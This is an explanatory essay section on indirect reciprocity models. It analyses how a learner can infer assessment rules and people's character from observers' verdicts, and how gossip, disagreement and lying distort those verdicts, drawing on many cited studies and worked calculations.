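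Verdicts are also harder to interpret in real life than in the models. *Reading the Room* points out that people often sanction each other through silence, avoidance or withdrawal of cooperation, without saying which rule the other person broke. Suppose observers never voice approval and voice disapproval only half the time. An open rebuke for helping a bad recipient still favors stern judging over simple standing by 19 to 1. Silence after such help favors simple standing by 0.975 ÷ 0.525, or about 1.9 to 1. The learner would need eight of these silences in a row to reach 99 to 1, which takes about 3,200 interactions.

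A learner also has to notice that the absence of a verdict is evidence. Li and colleagues describe a run in which a language model observed 173 compliant moves that contradicted its hypothesis about the rule, but revised the hypothesis only after breaking the rule itself.

### What kind of person the donor is

Now suppose the learner knows the rule and wants to know whether Ann is a discriminator, helps everyone, or never helps. The table gives the chance that each type earns approval for a single act, assuming that 95% of recipients are good, 5% of verdicts are wrong, assessment is public, and donors do what they intend. The share of good recipients would differ between rules in the long run, but holding it fixed makes the rules easier to compare.

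| Assessment rule | Discriminator | Helps everyone | Never helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 90.5% | 95% | 5% |
| Simple standing | 95% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Stern judging | 95% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Shunning | 90.5% | 90.5% | 5% |

Under all four rules, a learner can use verdicts to identify someone who never helps. Under stern judging, approval is ten times as likely for a discriminator as for someone who never helps, so two approvals in a row raise the odds that the person is a discriminator from even to 100 to 1.

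Verdicts do little to distinguish a discriminator from an unconditional helper. Under simple standing and shunning, the two types earn approval equally often, so no number of verdicts can separate them. A good reputation is slight evidence for an unconditional helper under image scoring and for a discriminator under stern judging. If 5% of donors help everyone and the rest are discriminators, learning that Ann has a good reputation raises the probability that she helps everyone from 5% to 5.2% under image scoring and lowers it to 4.8% under stern judging. Under stern judging, a learner relying on verdicts alone would need about 330 of them on a single discriminator to reach odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the correct type.

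The learner would do far better to watch what Ann does when Bob asks. If donors never make mistakes, one act toward a bad recipient is enough to settle the question, and when 5% of recipients are bad, about one act in 20 is of this kind.

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which cares about another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other player has the same attitude. It infers what others care about from the motives that would best explain their choices. When it played repeatedly with one partner, it recognized selfish partners after a few rounds but took longer to tell altruists from reciprocators like itself, since both begin by cooperating. In a group of ten, where everyone could watch everyone else and no two players met more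 than once, it separated altruists from reciprocators faster because it saw altruists helping players whom everyone knew to be selfish.

A refusal is hard to interpret even for an agent like this. If Ann refuses Bob, she may be selfish, she may be a reciprocator who thinks Bob is selfish, or she may be an altruist who meant to help but refused by mistake. To weigh these explanations, the agent has to estimate what Ann believes about Bob, which in principle leads to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this chain by having each player track only what a group of players has seen together.

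This works well when donors act by mistake, and cooperation survived even when more than 20% of acts went wrong. It works much less well when players misperceive what others do, because each assumes the others saw the same thing and their opinions diverge. Once 7.5% of perceptions were wrong, selfish players did best.

### Observers who allow for mistakes

So far the observers have taken every act at face value. Real observers might reason that Ann probably meant to help and something went wrong. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) modeled such observers in *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*. In their model, a donor who means to help fails with probability e₁, and an observer misperceives the act with probability e₂. An observer will therefore correctly see an intended act of help with probability

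ε = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

The second term covers failed help that the observer mistakes for help. Let ĝ be the share of people whom the observer believes to be good. Under simple standing, an observer who sees a donor help a good recipient gives the donor a good reputation with probability

εĝ ÷ [εĝ + e₂(1 − ĝ)]

The observer in effect approves at random with this probability each time. If two observers see the same act and follow the same rule, and both error rates are 5%, the one who believes that 90% of people are good approves 99% of the time, while the one who believes that 10% are good approves 67% of the time.

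Refusals are more troubling for a learner. Applying the same reasoning to someone who refuses a good recipient gives a probability of

(1 − ε)ĝ ÷ [(1 − ε)ĝ + (1 − e₂)(1 − ĝ)]

With 5% error rates and a belief that 90% of people are good, this comes to 47%. So when Ann refuses Carla, who covers for everybody, nearly half of the verdicts will be favorable, even though all the observers disapprove of refusing and are giving Ann the benefit of the doubt. A learner that assumes observers take acts at face value would probably conclude that they disagree about whether refusing is fine.

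A fall in observers' opinion of people in general would distinguish the two explanations. If observers are lenient because they think well of people, their leniency should then disappear. The same formula gives 9% approval when they believe that only half of people are good. If the rule itself excused refusals, approval would stay the same.

Morsky and colleagues found that better reasoning by observers mostly reduced cooperation, although they had expected that it might help observers agree and so support cooperation. With b three times c, and averaged over many starting mixtures of donor types, cooperation was lower under every rule except image scoring when assessment was public. Under image scoring, observers who allow for mistakes stop punishing helpers for accidents, and all three types of donor can coexist if there are enough discriminators at the start.

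Under shunning, Bayesian observers end up thinking badly of everyone, so their verdicts contain no information about the act or the donor. Under stern judging, when each observer keeps a private opinion, every type of donor ends up with a good reputation half the time, whether or not observers reason about mistakes. A learner then can't infer anything about how someone behaves from their good reputation.

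Biased beliefs can also make verdicts less informative. Optimistic observers think well of people who never help, so they keep helping them, which lets the habit of never helping spread. Very pessimistic observers refuse to help almost anyone. At both extremes, the verdict mainly reflects what the observer already believed.

These results give a learner less reason to assume that a group which cooperates well judges people accurately. Morsky and colleagues note that cooperation requires that people who never help fare badly, which is different from requiring that observers get everyone's reputation right. An observer who never excuses Ann will sometimes misjudge her but may still do more to keep the group cooperating than one who does.

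### Why the observer approved

An observer's verdict may also depend on something other than the rule. Suppose the colleague who praised Ann is her friend. Half the time the friend approves out of loyalty, whatever Ann did, and the rest of the time the friend follows the rule with 5% errors. The friend then approves with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975 if the rule approves of her act, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525 if the rule condemns it. The friend's approval is therefore only about 1.9 to 1 evidence that the rule approves, compared with 19 to 1 from a neutral colleague. The friend's disapproval is still 19 to 1 evidence (0.475 ÷ 0.025) that the rule condemns the act, the same as a neutral colleague's.

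Repeated approvals from one friend help the learner only if the friend's loyalty varies from one verdict to the next. If the friend decides afresh each time whether to be loyal, eight approvals of the same kind of act take the learner past 99 to 1. If half of all friends are always loyal and the other half never are, no number of approvals from one friend can raise the odds above 2 to 1, because an always-loyal friend would approve every time. To get past those odds, the learner has to ask someone else.

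People seem to reason in a similar way about punishment. Radkani and colleagues propose that someone who sees an authority punish an act imagines the authority weighing its own gain or loss, the harm to the person punished, and whether the punishment fits the wrong. The onlooker then infers from the choice both how much the authority cares about each of these and how wrong the act was. These inferences are made together and depend on each other. For example, if the authority had something to gain, the punishment is weaker evidence that it cares about justice.

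One experiment with 535 people varied whether the authority was an ally or a competitor of the person being judged. Participants learned more about how wrong the act was when an ally punished it or a competitor did not, since neither response served the authority's own interest. The effect was modest and was clear only when participants had no other information about the authority. In another experiment, 361 participants saw authorities who acted against their own interest as more just and less selfish.

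Radkani and colleagues tested the whole account by fitting their model to an earlier experiment and using it to predict the results of these two. Its predictions of how much people would change their minds about wrongness had an average correlation of 0.87 with the actual changes. Simpler models, which used the harm done and the punisher's gain or loss to learn each answer separately, reached 0.70 at best. This is fairly strong evidence that people draw these conclusions jointly, at least about authorities in invented societies.

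Much of the evidence on sanctions concerns punishment, but it suggests that verdicts are partly messages. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates disapproval. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats sanctions as signals that also teach bystanders what counts as acceptable. A learner that only watches is a bystander, so it may be able to learn from sanctions in the same way.

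Messages are hard to interpret because the people who send them think about how they will look. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* models punishers who consider what onlookers will conclude about their values and motives, and in this way reproduces published patterns of human punishment. Ann's colleague might praise her refusal in order to seem strict about shirkers, and say something else in private. The 2019 article *Punishment* argues that people's responses to punishment probably depend on the motives they attribute to the punisher, and that these motives are hard to identify. It offers this as a reason why participants in experimental games don't usually cooperate more after being punished.

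Since the learner has to infer the motive and the rule from the same verdicts, its starting assumptions can determine what it ends up believing. Radkani and colleagues tested this by showing two groups of 50 to 60 people an authority who harshly punished the same unfamiliar act on four consecutive days. One group began by thinking the act was wrong, and the other was unsure about the act but believed the authority was just. By the end, both groups thought the act was wrong and the authority was just, and their average ratings of the act differed by only 0.05 points on a seven-point scale.

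The researchers then compared the first group with people who initially thought the act was harmless. After the same four punishments, the two groups' views of the act were still 2 points apart. They also now differed by about 1.7 points on whether the authority cared about justice, though both had started out unsure. Two AI systems with different initial beliefs about what is harmful could split in the same way while watching the same restaurant, and more verdicts from the same people might only make each system surer of its own view.

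## What happens when observers disagree

Two people who watch the same restaurant can come to disagree, even if they follow the same rule and start with the same opinions. When assessment is private, a single mistake can be enough to make their opinions diverge.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla all follow stern judging, help only people they think well of, and begin by thinking well of each other. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, use a group of three like this one to show how a mistake grows:

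1. Bob covers a shift for Ann, but Carla gets the wrong idea and thinks badly of him.
2. Bob asks Carla to cover for him and she refuses. Ann and Bob think well of Bob, so they now think badly of Carla.

Carla then asks Ann to cover, and Ann refuses. Bob approves, but Carla thinks well of herself and condemns Ann. Ann and Bob now think well of each other and badly of Carla, who thinks badly of them both. All three have followed stern judging throughout, and they have made only one mistake between them. The split lasts because when Bob next helps Ann, Carla sees him helping someone she considers bad and thinks no better of him.

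Under simple standing, these events lead to the same split, but it soon ends. When Bob next helps Ann, Carla approves, because helping is always good under this rule. She is then willing to cover for Bob, and doing so restores her reputation with him and Ann. Carla thinks well of Ann again the next time Ann helps anyone.

Under image scoring, observers all agree that Carla was wrong to refuse Bob, and their disagreement about Bob lasts only until he next acts. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) notes that reputations under this rule change in the same way whether assessment is public or private, because the recipient's reputation doesn't affect the assessment. Bad reputations still pass from recipient to donor, but observers agree about who has one.

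The table shows what happens when two observers disagree about a recipient, follow the same rule and make no new mistakes.

| Assessment rule | Do they disagree about a donor who helps? | Do they disagree about a donor who refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | No | No |
| Simple standing | No | Yes |
| Stern judging | Yes | Yes |
| Shunning | Yes | No |

Under stern judging, nothing the donor does can bring the two observers back together. Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about a randomly chosen person, and let ν = 2μ(1 − μ) be the chance that exactly one of them makes a mistake when both judge the same act. If everyone sees every act, the chance that they disagree about the next donor is

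(1 − d)ν + d(1 − ν)

The share of the group on which two observers disagree settles at one half, however rare mistakes are. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, that share reaches a quarter after 17 verdicts on each person and about 43% after 50.

A simulation by Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, had a similar result. In a group of 100 people, 99% saw each act, and 1% of verdicts were wrong. After 5,000 acts, or about 50 per person, opinions were in disorder. Uchida and Sasaki also proved that the long-run share of good opinions is exactly one half whenever observers miss some acts or make mistakes.

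A stern judge approves of a discriminator when the two agree about the recipient, so once opinions are random, approval is random too.

Simple standing does much better because most people have good reputations with most observers. If a few people wrongly think badly of Bob, the next person he asks will probably help him anyway, and everyone will approve of that person. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) measured agreement as the chance that a second observer thinks well of someone if the first does. In a group of 100 where everyone saw every act and 2% of verdicts were wrong, agreement was about 98% under simple standing and 50% under stern judging.

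### Which rules survive private opinions

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) found that most of the leading eight norms are no longer stable once observers misperceive acts and don't share their opinions. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* reports that no rule is stable under private assessment when there are errors, although many are stable without them.

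Simple standing does better in other models. In *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (2017), where people are arranged in a ring and interact with their neighbors, simple standing maintained full cooperation when errors were private. Under stern judging, cooperation was full when errors were public but fell to zero when they were private.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested all 16 second-order rules against each other, with every observer seeing every act. Only three could be stable: simple standing, shunning, and a rule that condemns everyone. When a small share μ of verdicts is wrong, people help in about 1 − 2μ of interactions under simple standing, but in only about μ of them under shunning. Stern judging was never stable. Earlier simulations by Hilbe and colleagues had found that simple standing failed too. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to their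 having tested whether a few newcomers would earn more than everyone else, while the earlier simulations measured how likely newcomers were to take over a group when chance also plays a part.

In a second paper, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested each of the eight norms against people who always help and people who never do. The results depended mainly on how observers judge someone who helps a recipient with a bad reputation.

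| Verdict on a good donor who helps a bad recipient | Verdict on a bad donor who does so | Rules | Cooperation when wrong verdicts are rare | When the rule is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Either | Four, including simple standing | Nearly full | b between about 1 and 2 times c |
| Bad | Good | Two | About 80% | A wider range of b |
| Bad | Bad | Two, including stern judging | At most half | Never for stern judging; for the other, only if b is more than about 5 to 10 times c |

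Approving of help to a bad recipient stops disagreement from spreading, but it also leaves unconditional helpers uncondemned. Suppose everyone follows simple standing and 1% of verdicts are wrong. About 98% of observers think well of a typical discriminator, compared with 99% for someone who always helps. With b = 5 and c = 1, the unconditional helper gains 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 from receiving more help and loses 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 from giving more. Unconditional helpers therefore do slightly better and can spread, which eventually allows people who never help to spread too. Under public assessment, simple standing was stable with the same values of b and c.

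The upper limit of 2 depends on who the newcomers are. In the test of 16 rules, simple standing was stable at b = 3c with 10% of verdicts wrong. The most lenient newcomers in that test tried to think well of everyone, but sometimes misjudged a recipient and refused to help, so they gained less from their leniency.

Even simple standing fails if opinions are completely independent, as they are when only one person sees each act and nobody talks about it. Suppose only Carla sees how Ann treats Bob. Ann would like to act on Carla's opinion of Bob, but her own opinion of him tells her nothing about Carla's. Helping Bob therefore improves her chances with Carla by the same amount whether or not Ann thinks well of him. Her best strategy is to help everyone or to help nobody, depending on the payoffs. Murase and Hilbe proved that no rule for helping selectively is evolutionarily stable under these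 conditions, although a stable mixture of several strategies remains possible. Carla can't distinguish Ann's careful choices from random helping, and neither could a learner that hears only Carla's verdicts.

### Ways to bring opinions back together

In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, which Murase and Hilbe analyze, each person first forms an opinion of everyone else from one act they saw. People then gossip, and a listener replaces their own opinion of a third person with the speaker's. Enough gossip makes stern judging stable again.

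With b = 5, c = 1 and 10% of verdicts wrong, stern judging becomes stable once a second observer has more than about a 62% chance of thinking well of someone the first thinks well of. Under the model's copying rule, a restaurant of 20 people would need about 620 exchanges of gossip after each round of watching to reach that threshold, or 31 per listener. Even then, only about 56% of opinions would be good. Raising that to 81% would take about 4,000 exchanges, and complete agreement would give 90%. In a group twice as large, each person has to listen to four times as much gossip, because there are more people to discuss and more opinions to align. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions limits how large a group can be and still cooperate this way.

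Gossip also spreads mistakes. If the first person to talk about Bob is wrong, the others may agree on something false. Uchida and Sasaki point out that a false rumor can also create disagreement if it reaches only some people, whether or not anyone lied.

A public institution reduces the need for talk. If a manager keeps one record of who covers for whom and everyone relies on it, assessment is public and stern judging works as well as it did in the earlier models. But somebody has to maintain the record, and everyone has to trust it. Everyone also adopts the manager's mistakes, so if 10% of the verdicts are wrong, asking 20 employees what they think will not reveal which ones. Murase and Hilbe note that the burden of keeping opinions aligned could itself affect whether cooperation is stable.

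Observers can also take the donor's point of view. When Carla refuses Bob, Ann could ask whether the refusal was right given what Carla believed about him, instead of what Ann believes. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki list empathy among the mechanisms that earlier studies found helpful. To see how much it might help, suppose everyone is a discriminator and a stern judge, donors act as they intend, and everyone sees every act. For each verdict, an observer independently takes the donor's view of the recipient with probability E. The chance that two observers disagree about someone then settles at

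ν ÷ [1 − (1 − 2ν)(1 − E²)]

With 1% of verdicts wrong, disagreement falls from 50% without perspective-taking to about 20% if observers do it a quarter of the time, and to about 7% if they do it half the time. However, perspective-taking requires observers to know what the donor thought of the recipient, and a donor who simply didn't want to work the shift has a reason to claim that Bob is lazy.

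Observers can also keep a score for each person instead of recording only whether that person is good or bad. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) models observers who add a point for each act they approve of and subtract one for each act they disapprove of. With scores from −5 to 5, a person counts as good at zero or above. One misjudgment usually leaves this label unchanged, so it doesn't affect how the observer treats that person or judges those who help them.

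Four of the leading eight then kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misperceived 10% of acts. Groups also recovered faster from a single disagreement. Recovery time grew in proportion to group size N, whereas with only two labels it can grow as N log N. However, observers are slower to notice a real change in someone's behavior. Someone with a score of 5 can refuse five good recipients in a row and still count as good. The model also assumes that everyone uses the same scale and threshold, but people who have never discussed them may use different ones.

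In August 2026, Kobe University announced a model by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues, published as *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment*, in which observers update their opinion of the recipient as well as the donor. Under the most effective rule for judging recipients, "recipient image scoring," observers think well of anyone who receives help and badly of anyone who is refused it. If two observers disagree about Bob and both see Ann help him, they will then both think well of him.

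Tham and colleagues searched more than a million combinations of norms with private opinions and found 61 that were both stable and highly cooperative. All 61 included some updating of the recipient's reputation. Observers can do this just by seeing the act, without gossip or a public record.

But the agreement that recipient image scoring produces can be unfair to Bob. In the example of the three colleagues, Carla misjudges Bob and refuses to help him. Everyone who sees the refusal then thinks badly of Bob as well, although he has done nothing wrong. If 90% of the group think well of him and a randomly chosen discriminator decides whether to help, there is a 10% chance that everyone watching will think badly of him. Tham warns that this tendency could contribute to exclusion or bullying, and adds that whether people form opinions this way remains to be tested. If they do, a learner can't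 take Bob's bad reputation as evidence that he refuses to help others.

### Why pooling verdicts can mislead a learner

Averaging many observers' judgments works well against independent mistakes, but it does not remove disagreement that comes from their different opinions of the recipient.

Suppose Ann refuses Bob and all the observers are stern judges. If a share p of them think well of Bob and a share μ of verdicts are wrong, the expected share who approve is

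(1 − p)(1 − μ) + pμ

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas for private assessment also give the variation around this share. With N observers, the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/N). The table uses μ = 5%.

| Share who think badly of Bob | Expected approval of Ann's refusal | Standard deviation, 20 observers | Standard deviation, 2,000 observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 4.9 points | 0.5 points |
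| 70% | 68% | 4.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 40% | 41% | 4.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 0% | 5% | 4.9 points | 0.5 points |

A hundred times as many observers would make the random variation ten times smaller but leave the expected share the same. If only 40% think badly of Bob, the learner just gets a more precise estimate of 41%.

When observers disagree about someone's reputation, the learner can infer the wrong rule. Suppose it has seen Bob skip shifts and assumes that everyone thinks badly of him. It is trying to infer whether the observers follow stern judging, under which they would approve of someone refusing to help him, or shunning, under which they would disapprove. Of 20 observers, eight approve and 12 disapprove. If the learner treats each verdict as independent 19 to 1 evidence, the eight approvals cancel eight disapprovals, and the remaining four give odds of 19⁴, or about 130,000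 to 1, in favor of shunning. But all 20 follow stern judging, and the 12 disapprove because they think well of Bob. Adding more observers from the same group would make the learner more confident in the wrong rule.

The learner can avoid this by finding out what each observer thinks of Bob before it combines their verdicts. The 12 who like him would condemn Ann under either rule, so their verdicts can't help the learner choose between the rules. Suppose seven of the other eight approve and one disapproves by mistake, while one of the 12 approves by mistake. The odds are then 19⁶, or about 47 million to 1, in favor of stern judging.

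Once opinions under stern judging have become random, about half the group will approve of Ann whether she helps Bob or refuses. The learner then can't infer what she did from any number of verdicts unless it knows what the observers think of Bob. Under simple standing, 95% of observers approve of help whatever they think of the recipient, so the learner can safely pool verdicts on help, but not on refusals.

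A learner could estimate observers' opinions of each other by watching whom each one helps, but even a restaurant with 20 employees has 380 such opinions to track. Gossip or a public record reduces that number, but it also makes the verdicts less independent than they seem. If all 20 employees got their opinion of Bob from the same mistaken colleague, their verdicts on Ann will all depend on that mistake.

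## How approval can be manipulated under each rule

Manipulation here means changing verdicts without changing the conduct they are supposed to track. If Ann starts covering shifts because she wants people to like her, she isn't manipulating anyone, since her conduct has improved and the approval is accurate. She is manipulating approval if she covers shifts only when the manager is in the room. A colleague who lies about Bob can leave a learner with the same false verdict as one who misjudges him by accident, but accidents happen at random, while a liar can pick the cases where a false verdict matters most.

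People can manipulate approval in four main ways. A donor can exploit gaps in the rule, someone can ruin the recipient's reputation before the donor acts, observers can lie, and people can stage interactions for the learner to see. The calculations below are new unless a source is cited, and they use b = 5 and c = 1.

### Donors who exploit the rule

The simplest trick is to refuse to help and hope that nobody notices. *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2013) describes donors who sometimes do this whatever the recipient's reputation. If nobody notices, they get the reputation they would have earned by following the rule.

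When Ann refuses a good recipient, she saves c for certain. She loses a good reputation, worth b, only if her colleagues find out, which happens with probability p. In a group where everyone else is honest, cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

pb > c

Her colleagues have to find out about more than 20% of these refusals. The same condition applies to all of the leading eight, the rules that Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta tested.

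Once cheating is common, detection has to be better still, because a good reputation brings less help when other donors are withholding it. If everyone already cheats on a share k of their turns, the condition under simple standing and stern judging becomes

p > c ÷ [b(1 − k)]

When colleagues cheat half the time, Ann has a reason to be honest only if p is above 40%. When they cheat 80% of the time, she has no reason to be honest even if discovery is certain. Below the threshold, cheating grows until nobody helps anyone. The third-order rule called staying, which also tolerated the most mistakes, has lower thresholds of 33% and 56% in the same two cases.

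Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta mention the Yámana of Patagonia, who shared food even with people outside their families and excluded those who didn't share. Some Yámana reportedly still cheated when their catch was easy to hide.

Image scoring and shunning are open to the same trick, because all four common rules condemn refusing a good recipient. The rules differ more in how a donor can exploit them openly. Under image scoring, Ann can help whoever is easiest to help. Suppose that covering Bob's last half hour lowers her payoff by 0.2, while covering Carla's whole night lowers it by 1. Observers approve equally of both, so she can avoid Carla and gain a reputation worth 5 by giving up only 0.2. Simple standing lets her do this too. Under stern judging and shunning, she must help someone with a good reputation to earn approval, though she can still look for a small favor.

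Under simple standing and stern judging, a donor can also earn approval without helping anyone, because observers approve when a donor refuses a bad recipient. Suppose Ann never helps anyone, but takes her break whenever a reliable colleague is looking for someone to cover for them, so that people don't see her refuse. If half of the requests that people see her refuse come from bad recipients and 5% of verdicts are wrong, she earns approval 50% of the time. If all of those requests come from bad recipients, she earns it 95% of the time. Under image scoring and shunning, she would earn it only 5% of the time in either case.

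People seem to be more generous when more depends on their reputation. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (Giardini, Vilone and colleagues, 2021), 160 students contributed to shared pots and then gossiped about each other. At the end, randomly chosen leaders picked members for two new groups. In one version, only the group that contributed more was paid for this last stage. Students in that version contributed more throughout, and the difference became clearer as the selection approached. Their contributions were real, so they weren't cheating, but a learner that watched only the rounds before the selection could have overestimated how generous they usually were.

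The best defense is to check behavior that observers don't see. A system that runs the rota can do this because it has a record of every request, including those nobody overheard. If Ann accepts nine out of ten requests made in the kitchen but only one out of ten sent privately, the system should give little weight to the approval she gets in the kitchen.

### Ruining the recipient's reputation

Colleagues who believe Ann's rumor about Bob, and who follow simple standing or stern judging, sincerely approve when she refuses him.

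To see what the rumor is worth to her, suppose 10% of verdicts are wrong and the share of colleagues who approve of her equals the share who will help her next time. The table gives her payoff from the better choice, whether that is helping Bob or refusing him.

| Assessment rule | Nobody believes the rumor | Half believe it | Everyone believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
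| Simple standing | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Stern judging | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Shunning | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Without the rumor, Ann earns the most by helping Bob, which gives her 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. Under simple standing or stern judging, she can refuse him and earn 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if everyone believes the rumor. The most she can gain is 1, the cost of the shift, and she gains nothing unless more than 75% of her colleagues believe her.

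Suppose an agent spreads a rumor that Bob is bad, and only half of the observers believe it. Under simple standing, the rumor does her no harm, because she can still help Bob and everyone will approve. Under stern judging, it harms her, because the half who believe it will condemn her if she helps Bob and the other half will condemn her if she refuses.

Ann can't earn approval this way under shunning, but she can take it away from other people. Under both stern judging and shunning, observers disapprove of anyone who helps a person with a bad reputation. If Ann wants to damage Carla's reputation, she can slander whoever Carla helps without mentioning Carla. If everyone believes the slander, approval of Carla's help falls from 90% to 10%.

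#### When gossips have a reason to lie

Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, modeled a gossip who has a stake in how well both the listener and the target do. The gossip's payoff is

V(listener) × listener's payoff + V(target) × target's payoff

where each V measures the size of the stake and is negative for a rival. Suppose Bob is a good colleague and the listener will help him only after hearing so. The truth then costs the listener c and brings Bob b, so Ann does better to tell it only if

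V(Bob) × b > V(listener) × c

If Ann is Bob's rival and the listener's friend, she will lie. She will also lie if she doesn't care about Bob and wants to spare her friend the shift. Shared interests between gossiper and listener encourage a lie here, though they support honesty in games where the listener also gains by cooperating with a cooperative target. But the model covers only a single interaction. If the listener would earn a good reputation by helping Bob, a friend has more reason to tell the truth.

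*Nasty and Noble Notes* (Dores Cruz, van der Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested how shared interests affect gossip. One player chose whether to cooperate, an observer could send a true or false message about that choice, and a second player then decided how to respond. The laboratory version had 126 observers and 3,024 observations. Observers earned the same as the first player, the same as the second, or an amount that depended on neither.

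Observers who shared the first player's earnings lied more often, because they could gain by describing a defector as a cooperator. Those who shared the listener's earnings did not lie more, although they could have gained by describing a cooperator as a defector. Sharing interests with the listener may therefore be safer in practice than in the model. But these observers were not competing with the person they described, whereas Ann might be competing with Bob.

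#### Asking a second source

Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, gave people a reason to slander their rivals. In Budapest, 234 students played a series of Prisoner's Dilemma games, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They could send each other happy, neutral or sad faces about other players, and they rated their trust in everyone from 0 to 100.

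Each player's earnings also depended on how their average rating compared with those of five rivals. Every point of difference was worth 20 forints when competition was high and 2 when it was low. Messages about rivals were more negative than messages about other players.

In some sessions, players could ask a second person about the same target. This curbed negative gossip about rivals when competition was low, but not when it was high and players had the most to gain from slander. Cooperation didn't improve either, averaging 30.9% in these sessions and 41.8% in the control sessions. Players who could cross-check were more cautious about praising people with good reputations, and they often received contradictory messages.

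Cross-checking also requires independent sources, since a second colleague who is repeating Ann's rumor adds no evidence. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* examines whether people find gossip more credible when it comes from several independent sources, and less credible when the speaker and the target have competing interests. A learner could use both cues if it had data on who talks to whom and who competes with whom.

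### Observers who lie

Observers can also misreport their own opinions. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, added lying to the gossip model of Ohtsuki and colleagues. Each of 100 players keeps private opinions of the others. Between games, players ask each other about third parties and adopt whatever opinion they hear. A speaker follows one of four strategies:

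- report every reputation honestly
- call everyone good
- call everyone bad
- reverse every reputation

At the start, 80% of players were honest and 80% helped selectively, with the rest assigned at random. Strategies could then spread or die out. For each assessment rule, the researchers ran 1,700 simulations, 100 at each of 17 values of b from 1 to 5, with c = 1. They counted cooperation as surviving if its level was above 5% after 10,000 generations.

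| Assessment rule | How donors treated bad recipients | Runs that survived, 80% honest at the start | Runs that survived, 90% honest at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | Refused | 96 | 107 |
| Shunning | Punished | 89 | 105 |
| Image scoring | Punished | 2 | 2 |
| Stern judging | Refused | 0 | 0 |

In the second version, 90% of players also helped selectively at the start. Even simple standing survived in fewer than 6% of the baseline runs, and the 5% threshold is generous. Harsher punishment raised the number for shunning to 120 and left the number for image scoring at two.

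These numbers don't give a clean ranking of the four rules. Under image scoring and shunning, donors gave up some of their own payoff to punish bad recipients instead of refusing to help them, so those rules were tested under different conditions. Image scoring also fails even when everyone is honest, so its two surviving runs are weak evidence about lying. The comparison between simple standing and stern judging is fairer, because donors refused to help bad recipients under both. A lie about the recipient can change the verdict under stern judging whether the donor helps or refuses, but under simple standing it matters only if the donor refuses.

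#### Why honesty isn't rewarded

Speakers in this model neither gain nor lose by lying, so nothing favors honest ones. The frequencies of the four ways of speaking drift by chance, and by the end of the simulations they appeared to be randomly distributed.

Honest people make the problem worse by repeating what they hear. Suppose one speaker in five reverses every reputation they pass on. Then 20% of reports are wrong after one telling, 32% after two, and about 44% after four. Under public assessment with b = 5 and c = 1, helping no longer benefits the helper when more than 40% of verdicts are wrong. If roughly the same threshold applies here, a reputation that has passed through four speakers is too inaccurate to sustain cooperation.

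Számadó and colleagues also showed that people who reverse reputations cause disagreement to persist. The minority opinion of Bob tends to become more common, whether or not it is true. Gossip can then no longer bring people's opinions together, as it did for honest stern judges.

Honest mistakes in gossip do less damage than deliberate lies. In Giardini and Vilone (2016), *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, simulated players used gossip to choose members for their groups, and listeners sometimes misunderstood what they heard. Cooperation could survive even when listeners often mistook cooperators for defectors. Mistaking defectors for cooperators did more harm because it let defectors into groups. In their review of reputation research, Giardini and colleagues conclude that reputation systems can withstand a fixed rate of error but are vulnerable to strategic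 lying. Wu and colleagues point out that models usually hold the rate of error constant, whereas a dishonest strategy spreads if it is successful.

Slander can still lower cooperation if it is frequent enough. Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, simulated players who always reported that their last partner had defected. When partners met at random and tended to treat others as they expected to be treated, these players cooperated less than players who relied only on their own experience. Truthful gossip led to about as much cooperation as no gossip.

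#### How often people lie

People lie less than the deception model allows. Testori and colleagues cite an experiment by Fehr and Sutter in which 75% of gossip was true, 7% was false and the rest was unclear. But those participants had little to gain by lying. Testori and colleagues also cite an experiment by Peters and Fonseca in which people lied twice as often when they were competing.

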